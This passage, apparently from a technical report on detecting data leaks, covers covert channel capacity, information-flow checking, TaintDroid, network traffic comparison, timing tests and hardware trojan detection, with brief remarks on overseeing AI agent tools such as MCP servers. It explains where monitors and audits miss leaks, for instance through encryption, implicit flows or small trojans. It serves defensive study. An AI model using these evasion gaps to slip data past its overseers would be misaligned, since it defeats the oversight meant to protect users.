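Other programs using the same computer can disturb a signal. The developer writing on Multicians recalls a demonstration in which someone typed "trojan horse" into one process, and a second process typed it out soon after with a few wrong letters. This noise slows a channel down, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can still get the message through.

Suppose each use of a channel sends a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets the wrong one with probability *e*. The capacity is 1 − *H*(*e*) bits per use, where

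*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

The function *H* is Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a quarter of the signals arrive wrong, *H*(0.25) is about 0.81 and the capacity is about 0.19 bits per use. Leaking a 256-bit key would then take roughly 1,360 uses, compared with 256 on an error-free channel. The capacity is zero only when *e* is exactly one half, because the received bit then gives no information about the bit that was sent.

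Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) used this formula to connect capacity with noninterference, the rule that one user's actions must not change what another user sees. In its example, three users, here called Xavier, Yolanda and Zoe, can each flip a machine between two states, 0 and 1. Xavier wants to signal to Yolanda, who can see the state, while Zoe uses the machine for her own purposes.

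If Zoe never touches the machine, Xavier can send Yolanda one bit each time she looks. If there is a 25% chance that Zoe has flipped the state an odd number of times since Yolanda last looked, the capacity falls to 0.19 bits per look. If the chance is 50%, the capacity is zero. Yet the machine violates noninterference in all three cases, because Xavier's command changes what Yolanda sees.

Millen proved that noninterference guarantees zero capacity if the sender's actions are independent of everyone else's. The example shows that capacity can be zero even without noninterference. Noninterference is still the safer test, because the zero capacity in the example depends on Zoe's behaviour. If Yolanda learns what Zoe did, she can correct for it and read the full bit.

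### How much does one program reveal?

Quantitative information flow applies the same ideas to a single program by measuring how much an observer learns about a secret from the program's output. This helps with harmless programs that fail noninterference, such as a password checker.

Shannon leakage is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty, in bits. One guess at a random four-digit PIN leaks about 0.0015 bits, because the checker nearly always rejects the guess and the observer learns very little from a rejection.

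Min-entropy leakage measures how much the output improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If the chance rises from *V* to *V*′, the leakage is log₂(*V*′/*V*). An observer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN before seeing the checker's answer and, on average, a 2 in 10,000 chance afterwards, so the leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The two measures can disagree about which program is worse. Geoffrey Smith, who proposed min-entropy leakage as a measure in 2009, gave an example along these lines. Take a random 32-bit secret and two programs:

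- Program C outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- Program D always outputs the last five bits of the secret.

For a password or key, which an attacker needs to get exactly right, min-entropy leakage is a better measure than Shannon leakage. C reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while D always reveals 5 bits and leaves an observer to guess the other 27. Min-entropy leakage is about 29 bits for C and 5 for D. Shannon leakage is 4.17 bits for C and 5 for D, which makes D look slightly worse.

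### The Orange Book's limits

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, gives developers a rough idea of what leak rate is too high. It classes rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it.

Channels slower than 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings because they are built deep into any system of this kind, and removing them can slow the system for everyone.

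The guideline recommends that, wherever possible, a system be able to audit any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. Auditing means recording the operations that a channel uses so that administrators can spot a serious leak. The recommendation covers some channels below 1 bit per second. For example, a channel of 0.5 bits per second was acceptable in most settings but still worth being able to audit.

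In his 1999 retrospective, Millen stresses that these numbers were guidelines, not requirements. By then 100 bits per second no longer seemed high, because some hardware channels carried thousands and were almost impossible to avoid.

As with Lampson's bill, whether a limit is low enough depends on the size of the secret. This table shows how long three kinds of data would take to leak:

| Bits per second | 16-digit card number (54 bits) | 256-bit encryption key | 5-megabyte photo |
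|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 4.6 days |
| 1 | 54 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 1.3 years |
| 0.1 | 9 minutes | 43 minutes | 13 years |
| 0.001 | 15 hours | 3 days | 1,300 years |

A limit of 1 bit per second protects the photo quite well but hardly protects the key. Even at 0.001 bits per second, the whole key leaks in about three days. To prevent that for a year, the limit would have to be about 0.000008 bits per second.

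The National Computer Security Center made the same criticism in 1993, conceding that no specific policy justified the Orange Book's figures. It compared two systems. The first holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" limit, would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which the Center considered a negligible threat. The second creates 64-bit keys that each last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under eleven minutes, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

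It concluded that the people running a system should set the limits, because they know what data the system holds and a developer or evaluator usually doesn't.

### Small messages

Choosing a lower capacity limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because capacity is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a noiseless channel that gets slower with use. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third 4, and so on, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

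*n*/(2ⁿ − 1),

which approaches zero as *n* grows. The capacity is therefore zero, yet the channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. If a tick is a microsecond, it delivers 30 bits in about 18 minutes. Another of their examples sends 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and nothing but noise from then on. Its capacity is also zero.

Moskowitz and Kang propose adding a small message criterion, which states what leakage the owner of a system will tolerate in terms of three quantities:

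- the length of the message, in bits
- the time it takes to send
- its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives

Fidelity matters because a damaged message can still be useful. Suppose an attacker receives a 256-bit key and knows that at most three bits are wrong, but not which ones. A computer can quickly check all of the roughly 2.8 million possible keys, so for this secret, receiving 99% of the bits correctly is nearly as good as receiving all of them.

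Moskowitz and Kang offer the criterion as a template, without numbers. They also want analysts to keep using capacity, which works well for large files. A later survey, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a fast enough leak can compromise.

AI agents often handle small secrets, such as passwords and access keys, so the small message criterion suits them better than a limit on speed. Researchers have also begun to measure the capacity of the messages agents send.

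### Removing or slowing a channel

The surest remedy is to stop programs at different levels from sharing the resource. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of assigning each level a fixed portion of memory, so that no level can tell how much another is using. But one level may then run short while another has memory it isn't using. Processors are harder to divide. A system with several processors can run programs from only one level at a time, but if every waiting program has a different level, only one processor can be used.

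Some covert channels come from features that people need. Changing the system to delete directories along with their contents would remove the Secure Xenix directory channel, but existing UNIX programs may rely on the system not deleting directories that still contain files.

Adding noise sometimes has very little effect on performance. UNIX systems traditionally numbered new processes in order, so a program could tell from gaps in the numbers whether another program had started any. The Center put the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make that capacity negligible while barely slowing the system. Another method, called fuzzy time, disrupts timing channels by making the clock that programs see slightly inaccurate. It slowed one system by 5–6%.

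Running dummy programs to disturb a channel works less well. It can cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%, but it slows down the whole computer. A 75% cut would reduce the channel in Secure Xenix from 47.63 to about 12 bits per second, and a 256-bit key would then take 21 seconds to leak instead of 5.

Moskowitz and Kang calculated how noise affects a covert channel in a shared database. Fifteen users must all agree to each update, so a malicious program at a high security level can signal to a lower one by agreeing or refusing. Random refusals by the other users hide the signal but also block honest updates. Without them, the channel carries 1 bit per attempt. By their formulas, if each user refuses 10% of the time, the capacity falls to about 0.15 bits, but an honest update needs nearly five attempts on average. At 20%, the capacity is about 0.03 bits and an honest update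 needs 28 attempts.

A system can also slow a covert channel by adding delays. Channels that work by filling up a resource depend on error messages, which are rare in normal use, so the system can delay those messages without affecting most users. Delays disrupt normal use more when a channel relies on everyday operations.

Moskowitz and Kang designed the pump, a device that passes data from a low security level to a high one. The low-level sender needs confirmation that each message has arrived, but a high-level program could leak information to it by varying how quickly it confirms. The pump therefore stores the message and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on the receiver's recent speed. Moskowitz and Kang report that the pump keeps data moving at normal speed when the two sides respond about equally fast, and that it makes even small messages hard to leak quickly.

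### Auditing

Auditing is the only one of these remedies meant to detect a leak in progress. The system records each operation that could send or receive a signal, and an administrator looks for suspicious patterns.

The National Computer Security Center found serious difficulties with using audit logs to detect covert channels. Honest programs constantly use the same operations that carry signals, such as creating files. Audit records of the time usually didn't include the shared variable that a program had changed, so an auditor often couldn't tell which channel a program was using, or whether it was using one at all. Senders can also encrypt the data first, which makes it look like noise. Some timing channels are impractical to audit because they depend on events, such as memory accesses, that happen too often to record. A program may also finish leaking a small secret before anyone reads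 the log.

Covert channels are also hard to exploit. Millen notes that an attacker has to plant a program, have it find the valuable data, and run a receiver at the same time, all without setting off an alarm. A tool that can already send data over the internet doesn't need a covert channel unless someone is watching its connections. For years nobody would say publicly whether attackers had ever used covert channels. Millen recalls that Bob Morris, a former chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center, confirmed at a workshop in the 1990s that they had.

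## Can following the data through a program expose a leak?

An investigator can label sensitive data and follow it through a program to see whether it reaches an outsider. This method examines the program itself, whereas covert channel analysis examines the computer that programs share. It works well on software that copies data out openly, but less well when the program's author is trying to hide the leak. It also can't show on its own whether the user wanted the data sent.

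An overseer can follow the data by analysing the code before it runs or by watching the program as it runs. An overseer who can do neither can still change the data and check whether anything visible changes with it.

### Labels and how they combine

Access controls determine which programs may open a file, but not where the contents go afterwards. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) sets out rules for where they may go. Every variable and file gets a label, called a security class, and a policy specifies which classes information may flow into from each class.

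Suppose a tool handles medical and financial records. The possible labels are "none", "medical", "financial" and "both". Data may flow only to a place whose label covers everything in the data's label, so a medical record may go into a file labelled "medical" or "both" but not "financial". The connection to the tool's author is labelled "none", so neither kind of record may go there.

When a program combines data, the checker combines the labels. An insurance quote based on a medical record and a salary gets the label "both". Denning uses the symbol ⊕ for this. *A* ⊕ *B* is the lowest class that both *A* and *B* may flow into. If a program calculates *y* from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the assignment is allowed only if

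label(*x*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(*x*ₙ) → label(*y*),

where → means "may flow into". Ordinary constants, such as the number 5, get the lowest label because they reveal nothing about anyone.

A set of classes is a lattice if every pair has a lowest class above it, as here, and a highest class below it. With this structure, checking takes little computation. The checker combines labels as it reads a calculation and makes one comparison at the end. It can also check each assignment separately, because if *A* may flow into *B* and *B* into *C*, then *A* may flow into *C*.

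### Explicit and implicit flows

For many purposes two labels are enough: high for secrets, and low for anything an outsider can see. Suppose a tool that searches medical records contains these five lines:

```
1  summary := diagnosis
2  log := summary
3  flag := 0
4  if diagnosis = "diabetes" then
5      flag := 1
```

The diagnosis and the summary are high. The tool sends the log and the flag to its author, so both are low.

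Lines 1 and 2 copy the diagnosis into the log through another variable, which is an explicit flow. Line 5 creates an implicit flow. It only copies the number 1, which isn't secret, but the diagnosis determines whether the line runs, so the author can tell from the flag whether the patient has diabetes.

*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a checker that catches both flows before the program runs. It allows line 1, because both variables are high, and rejects line 2, which moves high data into a low variable. For a conditional statement, the checker requires that data with the condition's label be allowed to flow into every variable that the branches change. The condition in line 4 is high and the flag is low, so the checker rejects that statement too.

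Taint tracking marks secret data while the program runs and copies the mark whenever the program copies the data. The mark passes from the diagnosis to the summary to the log, and the tracker raises an alarm when the tool sends the log. The flag gets no mark because its value, the number 1, was not copied from marked data.

A more careful tracker also marks anything that changes inside a branch that depends on marked data. It marks the flag if the patient has diabetes. For any other patient, line 5 doesn't run and the flag stays at 0, unmarked, so the author still learns that the patient doesn't have diabetes. Denning reproduces a short program by J. S. Fenton whose output always equals the secret but is never marked. Denning proposes analysing the code first and inserting instructions that update the mark whichever way the branch goes.

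| Method | Copy in the log | Signal in the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Static checking | Caught | Caught |
| Taint tracking | Caught | Missed |
| Taint tracking that also marks branches | Caught | Caught only if the patient has diabetes |
| Comparing two runs | Caught if the diagnoses differ | Caught only if exactly one diagnosis is diabetes |

### Checking the code before it runs

A static checker examines every branch of a program, including one whose trigger random tests would almost never hit. It also avoids a leak that can occur when a monitor blocks forbidden operations. Denning points out that a program could deliberately attempt a certain number of forbidden operations, and an owner who can read the record of blocked attempts would learn that number.

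Following the data this way produces false alarms. Since no checker can be right about every program, Denning and Denning chose to reject any program that contains a forbidden flow, even if the flow can never happen. Their example copies a secret only if a variable both equals zero and doesn't equal zero. The checker rejects the program even though the copy never runs.

Some leaks also get past the basic rules. In another of Denning and Denning's examples, a program keeps adding a secret number to a running total, and after each addition it writes the number of additions so far to a public file. The program stops when the total becomes too large for the machine to hold. Dividing the largest number the machine can hold by the last count in the file gives roughly the secret. Denning and Denning suggest switching off such error stops unless the program states what should happen, so that the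 checker can examine those instructions too. They consider running time and power consumption beyond their method, but it can cover file locks if someone labels the locks like any other variable.

Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, found the earlier arguments for these rules unsatisfactory and supplied a proof. Many compilers use types to reject mistakes such as adding a number to a true-or-false value. Volpano and colleagues made the security label part of each variable's type, so that the compiler also rejects forbidden flows. They proved that every program that passes this check satisfies noninterference, which means that changing the high inputs doesn't change the low results, provided the program finishes.

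The checker misses no leaks within the limits of that proof, but those limits are narrow. The proof covers a small language with whole numbers, branches and loops, and no input or output operations. It also doesn't cover how long the program takes to run.

Andrew Myers later added security labels to Java in a language called Jif. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) write in *TaintDroid* that such languages require careful development and often don't work with existing software. This is a serious obstacle for an overseer checking a stranger's tool, because someone would have to label the code and probably rewrite parts of it. A marketplace could require tool authors to do this work, but an author's own check would be worth little unless the marketplace repeated it.

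### TaintDroid

Most phone apps come without source code, so *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) modified the Android operating system to track private data while apps ran.

TaintDroid marks data where it enters the system, such as when an app requests the phone's location, the address book or the device's serial number. It stores a 32-bit tag next to each variable, with one bit for each kind of data it can track. If an app combines two variables, the result gets all the marks from both, which is how Denning's ⊕ works for sets of labels. When marked data reaches the network, TaintDroid records the kind of data, the app and the destination.

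Tracking every machine instruction would have made the phone 2–20 times slower, so Enck and colleagues tracked some things more coarsely. Each file has one tag, and so does each message between apps. They also stopped apps from loading their own native libraries, which contain machine code that the tracker can't follow. About 5% of popular free apps included such a library.

The TaintDroid researchers started with 1,100 popular free apps and kept the 358 that could use the internet and at least one of the location, camera and microphone. They picked 30 of these at random and tried out their features by hand. TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions of private data. The researchers judged 37 to be clearly legitimate and the other 68, which came from 20 apps, to be potential misuse.

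Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers. Only two of those 15 showed a licence agreement when first opened, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. One app sent details such as the phone number and SIM card serial number immediately after installation, before anyone had used it.

The researchers compared TaintDroid's alarms with recorded network traffic and found no false alarms, but only after they had switched off tracking for one data source, the number that identifies a mobile subscriber. That number begins with codes for the country and the network, which Android uses as settings, so the mark spread to large amounts of unrelated data. The researchers could not measure how many leaks TaintDroid missed, because that would have required the apps' source code.

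The 2010 version slowed a demanding processor benchmark by 14%. The slowdown rose to 32% on a later version of Android, which translated apps into faster machine code as they ran. Users would hardly have noticed either slowdown, since setting up a phone call took 26 milliseconds longer.

TaintDroid doesn't follow implicit flows or covert channels, and it loses track of data once it leaves the phone. Enck and colleagues say that a truly malicious app can get around it. They argue that using implicit flows to do so would be a sign of malice, which static analysis might detect. The study is therefore good evidence that taint tracking exposes careless or commercially motivated data collection, but not that it stops a developer who expects monitoring.

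Following the data also reveals only what an app does during the test. In 2012 the researchers tried updated versions of the same apps. Twenty still existed and 18 of them ran. Of the eight surviving apps that had sent locations to advertising or analytics servers, three did so again. The other five may have stopped, or the testers may not have triggered the behaviour. A shopping coupon app seemed to have improved, but its log contained an error message with a web address that included the phone number, location and email address. The app might have sent all of these if it hadn't failed.

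Researchers have since adapted this kind of tracking to computer chips and to AI agents.

### When a leak looks like a feature

A weather app has to send the user's location somewhere, so a checker that forbade every flow from high to low would reject it. Useful programs need declassification, the permitted release of some secret data. In a language with security labels, the programmer marks the points where high data may become low, and the checker accepts releases only there.

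The hard part is writing the permission. If an email tool may send the text of an email to the mail server, the checker would also allow a hidden copy to the tool's author, because that copy goes to the same server. The permission has to restrict the email to the recipients the user chose. Limiting the content can be just as hard. A payroll tool with permission to publish average salaries can publish one person's salary by averaging over a group of one.

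A malicious author would write permissions that allow the leak, and most users don't know enough about a tool to write their own.

The TaintDroid results show that whether a transmission counts as a leak depends heavily on context. Enck and colleagues sorted transmissions by whether the user had consented, either by accepting terms or by doing something that obviously required the data. The note-taking app Evernote sent users' locations to both Evernote and Google's analytics service, and in 2012 they decided that users had implicitly agreed only to the first. They counted it as consent when The Weather Channel's app asked for permission to use the location for advertising, but not when a solitaire game displayed a link to its privacy policy in small print for a few seconds.

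Astrid, a to-do list app, also sent address book entries to an analytics company when a user put a contact's name in the title of a task. The researchers thought this was an accident. The tracker can't distinguish an accidental leak from a deliberate one, because the data takes the same path in both cases.

About 35% of the transmissions TaintDroid flagged in 2010 were clearly legitimate. It had followed the data correctly each time, but an overseer who treated every alarm as a leak would have been wrong about these.

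### Comparing runs with different data

Paired runs test directly whether secrets affect what an outsider sees. A verifier that has the code can use self-composition, which joins a program to a copy of itself with renamed variables. For the medical tool, the combined program has two diagnoses, two logs and two flags. The verifier tries to prove that the logs match and the flags match, whatever the diagnoses are. The proof fails because some pairs of diagnoses, such as diabetes and asthma, make the logs or the flags differ.

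Self-composition is more precise than labels. It can accept the program that Denning and Denning's checker wrongly rejected, because the forbidden copy never runs in either half. But the verifier has to analyze what the program calculates, not just which variables it uses. Loops can make this very difficult, and the verifier may give no answer.

An auditor who doesn't have the code can compare an app's network traffic across runs. The auditor first runs the app several times with the same inputs to learn which parts of the traffic vary anyway, such as timestamps. Then the auditor changes one input, perhaps the user's name, and runs the app again. A new difference in the traffic suggests that the app sent the name, or something calculated from it, off the machine.

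Following the data through a program can find data that a simple search would miss. In the 2010 study, 11 apps sent locations to advertising servers as readable text, and four sent them to an analytics company in a binary format, which a text search of the traffic for the coordinates would have missed. Another app sent a hash of the phone's serial number, a scrambled value calculated from it. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the results from two phones, a small differential test.

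Enck and colleagues name two earlier tools, TightLip and Privacy Oracle, that look for leaks while treating an app as a black box. They warn that this kind of analysis fails if the app encrypts private data before sending it. Good encryption is randomized, so the same inputs produce different traffic each time.

An auditor who controls the device can often remove the standard encryption used for web traffic by installing a certificate that the app trusts. If the app has already encrypted the data itself, the auditor can see only where the messages go, when the app sends them and how large they are. Size can still be informative, since a message that gets longer when the user's name gets longer may contain the name. Taint tracking works better on encrypted data, because the mark can stay on the data while the app encrypts it.

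Traffic comparison also misses any leak that the chosen inputs don't trigger. For example, changing the diagnosis from asthma to flu in the medical tool changes the log but not the flag.

### Timing tests

Auditors can also compare how long a program takes on different inputs. Cryptographers do this because attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in timing. *Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2016) introduced dudect, a widely used tool for this. It runs code many times on two classes of input, such as one fixed value and a series of random ones, and tests whether the times differ.

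The test statistic is Welch's *t*:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

For each class, *m* is the average time, *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the times vary) and *n* is the number of measurements. The formula divides the difference between the averages by the difference that chance alone would typically produce.

Suppose one class takes two processor cycles longer on average, and the times in both classes have a standard deviation of 100 cycles. With 10,000 measurements of each class, *t* is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. With a million of each, it is about 14. *t* grows with the square root of the number of measurements when the difference is real, but not when it is due to chance.

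*With Great Power Come Great Side Channels* (Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues, 2024) reports that dudect performs 102 of these tests. One uses all the measurements, 100 leave out the slowest ones at different cut-offs, and one compares how much the times vary. The tool reports a leak if any test with at least 10,000 measurements gives a value above 10. A value of 2 is often enough in ordinary statistics, but with 102 tests, some would probably reach 2 by chance.

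The *dudect* documentation includes a test of code with a deliberate timing leak. After about 10,000 measurements, *t* was only 0.36, and the tool printed "For the moment, maybe constant time". By about 20,000, *t* had passed 11. For a comparison function without a leak, *t* was still below 3 after 70 million measurements. The tool never reports that code is safe, and it runs until it finds a leak or the user stops it.

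Dunsche and colleagues measured how often such tests are wrong. They built a server with artificial delays of known length and ran each tool 1,000 times. They also tested their own tool, RTLF, which compares times at nine points, from the fastest 10% to the fastest 90%. RTLF sets its thresholds by resampling the measurements. The user chooses the acceptable rate of false alarms, which was 9% in these tests.

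| Difference in delay | Measurements per class | dudect | RTLF | Single *t*-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30,000 | 98.8% | 100% | 14.2% |
| 1% | 30,000 | 0.2% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 50.9% | 97.5% | 31.6% |
| None | 30,000 | 0% | 5.9% | 30.6% |
| None | 500,000 | 0% | 2.7% | 8.8% |

The percentages show how often each tool reported a leak, so those in the last two rows are false alarms. dudect never raised one, but it missed the 1% leak in nearly all the smaller samples and about half the larger ones. The single *t*-test raised false alarms in nearly a third of the smaller samples, which makes its apparent success with the 1% leak hard to trust.

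More measurements help, but no sample size can rule out a leak. Dunsche and colleagues note that two sets of times can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so for any number of measurements there is some difference too small to detect. Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because they can reveal differences that no attacker could use. *SILENT* (Dunsche et al., 2025) presents a test designed not to flag negligible leaks.

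Flaws in the measurements can also look like leaks, because the *t* statistic shows that two sets of times differ but not why. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) warns that a biased set-up will produce false reports, and describes running tests directly on the hardware to reduce outside noise.

Despite these problems, timing tests find real leaks. Dunsche and colleagues used RTLF to test 823 versions of 11 software libraries that encrypt internet connections. Most of the libraries had been vulnerable for long periods to at least one of three known attacks. In the newest versions, the researchers found eight potential vulnerabilities with RTLF and traced seven of them to specific places in the code.

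A pass covers only the inputs and observations that the tester chose. If a tester times the medical tool on patients with asthma and patients with flu and finds no difference, the tool could still take longer for patients with diabetes. CRoCS, a cryptography research group, notes that dudect won't detect that a program takes different paths through its code if the paths take exactly the same time. Someone who could observe the processor's cache might still tell the paths apart. The *dudect* documentation answers "Absolutely not" to the question of whether code that passes really runs in constant time.

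### What each method needs

| Method | What the overseer needs | Common false alarms | Common misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checking | Source code with labels | Flows that can never happen; permitted releases | Timing and other covert channels |
| Self-composition | Code and a verifier | Permitted releases | Anything the model of the program leaves out |
| Taint tracking | A modified machine to run the tool on | Marks that spread too far; permitted releases | Implicit flows; features nobody used in the test |
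| Traffic comparison | Repeated runs and readable traffic | Content that changes by itself; permitted releases | Data the tool encrypts; leaks that wait for a trigger |
| Timing tests | Thousands to millions of runs | Biased measurements | Small differences; inputs nobody tried |

An overseer with enough access and expertise can use any of these methods on a local tool. Many MCP servers have public source code, so static checking is possible, though someone still has to supply the labels.

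With a remote tool, the overseer can usually only compare runs, and can see only the requests sent to the server, the replies and their timing. The request is supposed to contain the user's data, so it will change when the data changes, whether or not the operator passes the data on.

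## Can measuring a finished chip reveal a circuit that leaks?

A chip may do its job perfectly and still contain a malicious change, called a hardware trojan. The buyer usually can't see the chip's circuits. But every circuit uses power, takes time and gives off weak electromagnetic waves, so an extra circuit should affect measurements of the chip. Attackers use these signals, known as side channels, to steal keys from chips that have no trojan, and researchers have tried to use them to find trojans.

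### How a trojan gets into a chip

Few companies make a whole chip alone. A designer typically buys ready-made blocks from other firms, combines them using design software and sends the result to an outside factory. *HOST Hardware Trojans I* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, lists places where someone could interfere, including the bought-in blocks, the scripts that run the design software, and the masks, which are the stencils a factory uses to print the circuit. A trojan in a bought-in block ends up in every chip, while a factory could choose to alter only some.

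Most trojans have a trigger and a payload. The trigger monitors signals inside the chip for a rare event, and the payload then does the harm. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) describes a trigger that also counts how often the event happens. With a ten-bit counter, the event has to happen 1,024 times before the payload acts, so a tester who causes it once by accident sees nothing unusual. Other trojans have no trigger and are always on.

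### Why factory tests miss it

Factory tests look for manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire, by feeding inputs to the chip and checking its outputs. They will almost certainly miss a trigger activated only by one rare value, just as random software tests would.

Jin and Makris distinguish trojans with explicit payloads, which change signals inside the circuit, from those with implicit payloads, which only read those signals and do harm in another way, such as by transmitting a radio signal. Testing every input could probably expose an explicit payload, but no functional test can detect an implicit one, because the outputs stay correct.

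Researchers have built trojans of this sort to learn how hard they are to detect. Lin, Burleson and Paar (2009) designed a circuit called MOLES that leaks an encryption key by slightly varying how much power the chip uses. It has fewer than 50 gates, the basic building blocks of a circuit, and its signal is weaker than the normal noise in the chip's power use. In 2017 Maik Ender and colleagues described a trojan that adds no gates, so a search for extra circuitry would find nothing. It alters the timing of existing gates so that a chip designed to hide its key from power measurements begins to reveal it.

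### Fingerprinting a chip's power use

In 2007 Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues proposed a way to find trojans by comparing chips of the same design. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017) calls it the seminal detection method. It works as follows:

1. Take a few chips, run a fixed set of inputs on them and record how much power they use. Repeat the measurements and average them to reduce noise.
2. Take these chips apart layer by layer and compare X-ray scans with the original masks to confirm that they are clean. This is expensive and destroys the chips.
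3. Work out how power use normally varies between clean chips. This is the fingerprint.
4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and flag any whose power use falls outside the normal range.

The method can work on a trojan that hasn't been triggered, because idle gates still leak a little current and the trigger circuit uses some power while monitoring for the event that activates it.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of circuits for AES and RSA, two widely used encryption methods. Their trojans ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the circuit's size, and they simulated manufacturing variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%. UNM reports that they could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. Comparing power use wasn't enough to find the small trojans, so they used a statistical technique to separate a trojan's effect from normal variation.

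Jin and Makris were less optimistic. They thought the method worked when the trojan was fairly large and the variation fairly low, but noted that variation in advanced manufacturing could reach ±7.5%, which might hide a small trojan.

### Telling a trojan from ordinary variation

Manufacturing leaves small differences in each chip's transistors and wires, so some chips use more power than others. Measuring power can reveal a trojan only if the trojan's effect stands out from these differences.

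Suppose that honest chips of one design use 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts, and that a trojan adds 0.1. If a single reading is typically off by 1 milliwatt, averaging 10,000 readings reduces the error to

1/√10,000 = 0.01 milliwatts,

which is ten times smaller than the trojan's effect. The buyer now knows very precisely that a chip uses, say, 101.3 milliwatts. But plenty of honest chips use that much, so the buyer still can't tell whether this one has a trojan.

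More measurements helped with the timing tests described earlier because the tester was comparing two sets of inputs on the same machine. Here the buyer is comparing different chips, and taking more readings from each chip does not reduce the differences between them.

The table shows how many infected chips a buyer would catch while accepting false alarms on 5% of uninfected chips. It assumes that power use follows a bell curve and that measurement error is negligible.

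| Power added by the trojan | Standard deviation between honest chips | Infected chips caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliwatts | 2 milliwatts | 5.5% |
| 2 milliwatts | 2 milliwatts | 26% |
| 6 milliwatts | 2 milliwatts | 91% |
| 0.1 milliwatts | 0.02 milliwatts | More than 99.9% |

In the first row, the test is barely better than flagging 5% of chips at random. The last row has the same small trojan, but the chips without a trojan differ much less from one another.

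A buyer can sometimes detect a circuit that leaks information by comparing measurements from the same chip. A chip whose transistors leak current may use 2 milliwatts more than average in every operation, but the difference in power between two operations will be almost the same as in other chips. If that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.02 milliwatts among chips without a trojan, a trojan that adds 0.1 milliwatts during one of the operations is easy to see. Agrawal and colleagues did something similar with many measurements at once, looking for combinations that hardly vary among chips without a trojan but change when one is present.

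Averaging measurements over many chips can also help. UNM describes a 2016 method by Dylan Ismari and colleagues in which random differences between chips cancel out, while the effect of a trojan present in every chip remains. In the example above, the buyer would need to average about 3,600 chips to reduce the uncertainty to a third of the trojan's effect. The buyer would also need to know what the average should be without a trojan, and the method would miss a trojan that the factory added to only a few chips.

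Jim Aarestad and colleagues tested a related method on 45 real chips in 2010. Each chip contained transistors that the researchers could switch on to imitate the extra current a trojan would draw. They measured the current at four points on the chip and plotted the readings for each pair of points, giving six plots. Trojan-free chips fell close to a line in each plot, and the researchers classed a chip as infected if it fell too far from the line in any of them. They detected more of the imitation trojans after correcting for differences in the chips' power wiring. The test included real manufacturing variation, but a switchable current is simpler than a working trojan.

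### Measuring delays

A trojan can also slow the signals it connects to. One extra gate adds almost nothing to the power use of a chip with a million gates, but it adds roughly 5% to the delay of a path that runs through 20 gates. Even a trigger that only reads a signal slows it slightly, because the connection adds electrical load. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018) calls this an observer effect.

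Jin and Makris tested delay fingerprints in a simulation of a chip for DES, an older encryption method. They generated 990 clean chips and 800 infected ones, with variation of ±7.5%. They ran 163 test patterns on each chip and recorded the delay at each of its 64 outputs. For each output, they reduced a chip's delays to three numbers, plotted these as a point in three-dimensional space, and drew the smallest convex boundary around the points for the clean chips. They classified a chip as infected if it fell far outside the boundary for any output.

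Three of the four trojans were small comparators that changed a signal when two others matched. They took up only 0.13% of the circuit, but the method caught all 600 chips that contained them. The fourth was a counter that read a signal without changing it. It was nearly six times larger, but the method caught only 36% of the 200 chips that had it.

This is a poor result for finding leaks because the counter represented implicit payloads, which can leak a secret without changing any signal in the circuit. Jin and Makris also used all 990 clean chips to draw the boundaries, which left none for measuring how often the method flags a clean chip.

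### The golden reference

Fingerprinting needs a golden reference, meaning a chip known to be clean. The buyer can establish one by destructively inspecting a few chips, but only if there is a trustworthy design to compare them with. If the trojan came in a circuit block bought from a supplier, the masks include it. The sample chips would then match the masks, and the trojan would be part of the reference fingerprint.

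A clean chip from one factory can't serve as the reference for another factory's chips either, because their manufacturing processes are too different (*LASCA*, 2020).

One alternative is to simulate what a clean chip should do. *LASCA* describes earlier work that combined a trusted simulation with measurements of test structures, which showed how the manufacturing process had varied. That method measured power and could miss trojans with only a few gates. *LASCA* proposes measuring delays instead, again without a golden chip. Simulation removes the need to destroy chips, but the buyer still has to trust the design being simulated.

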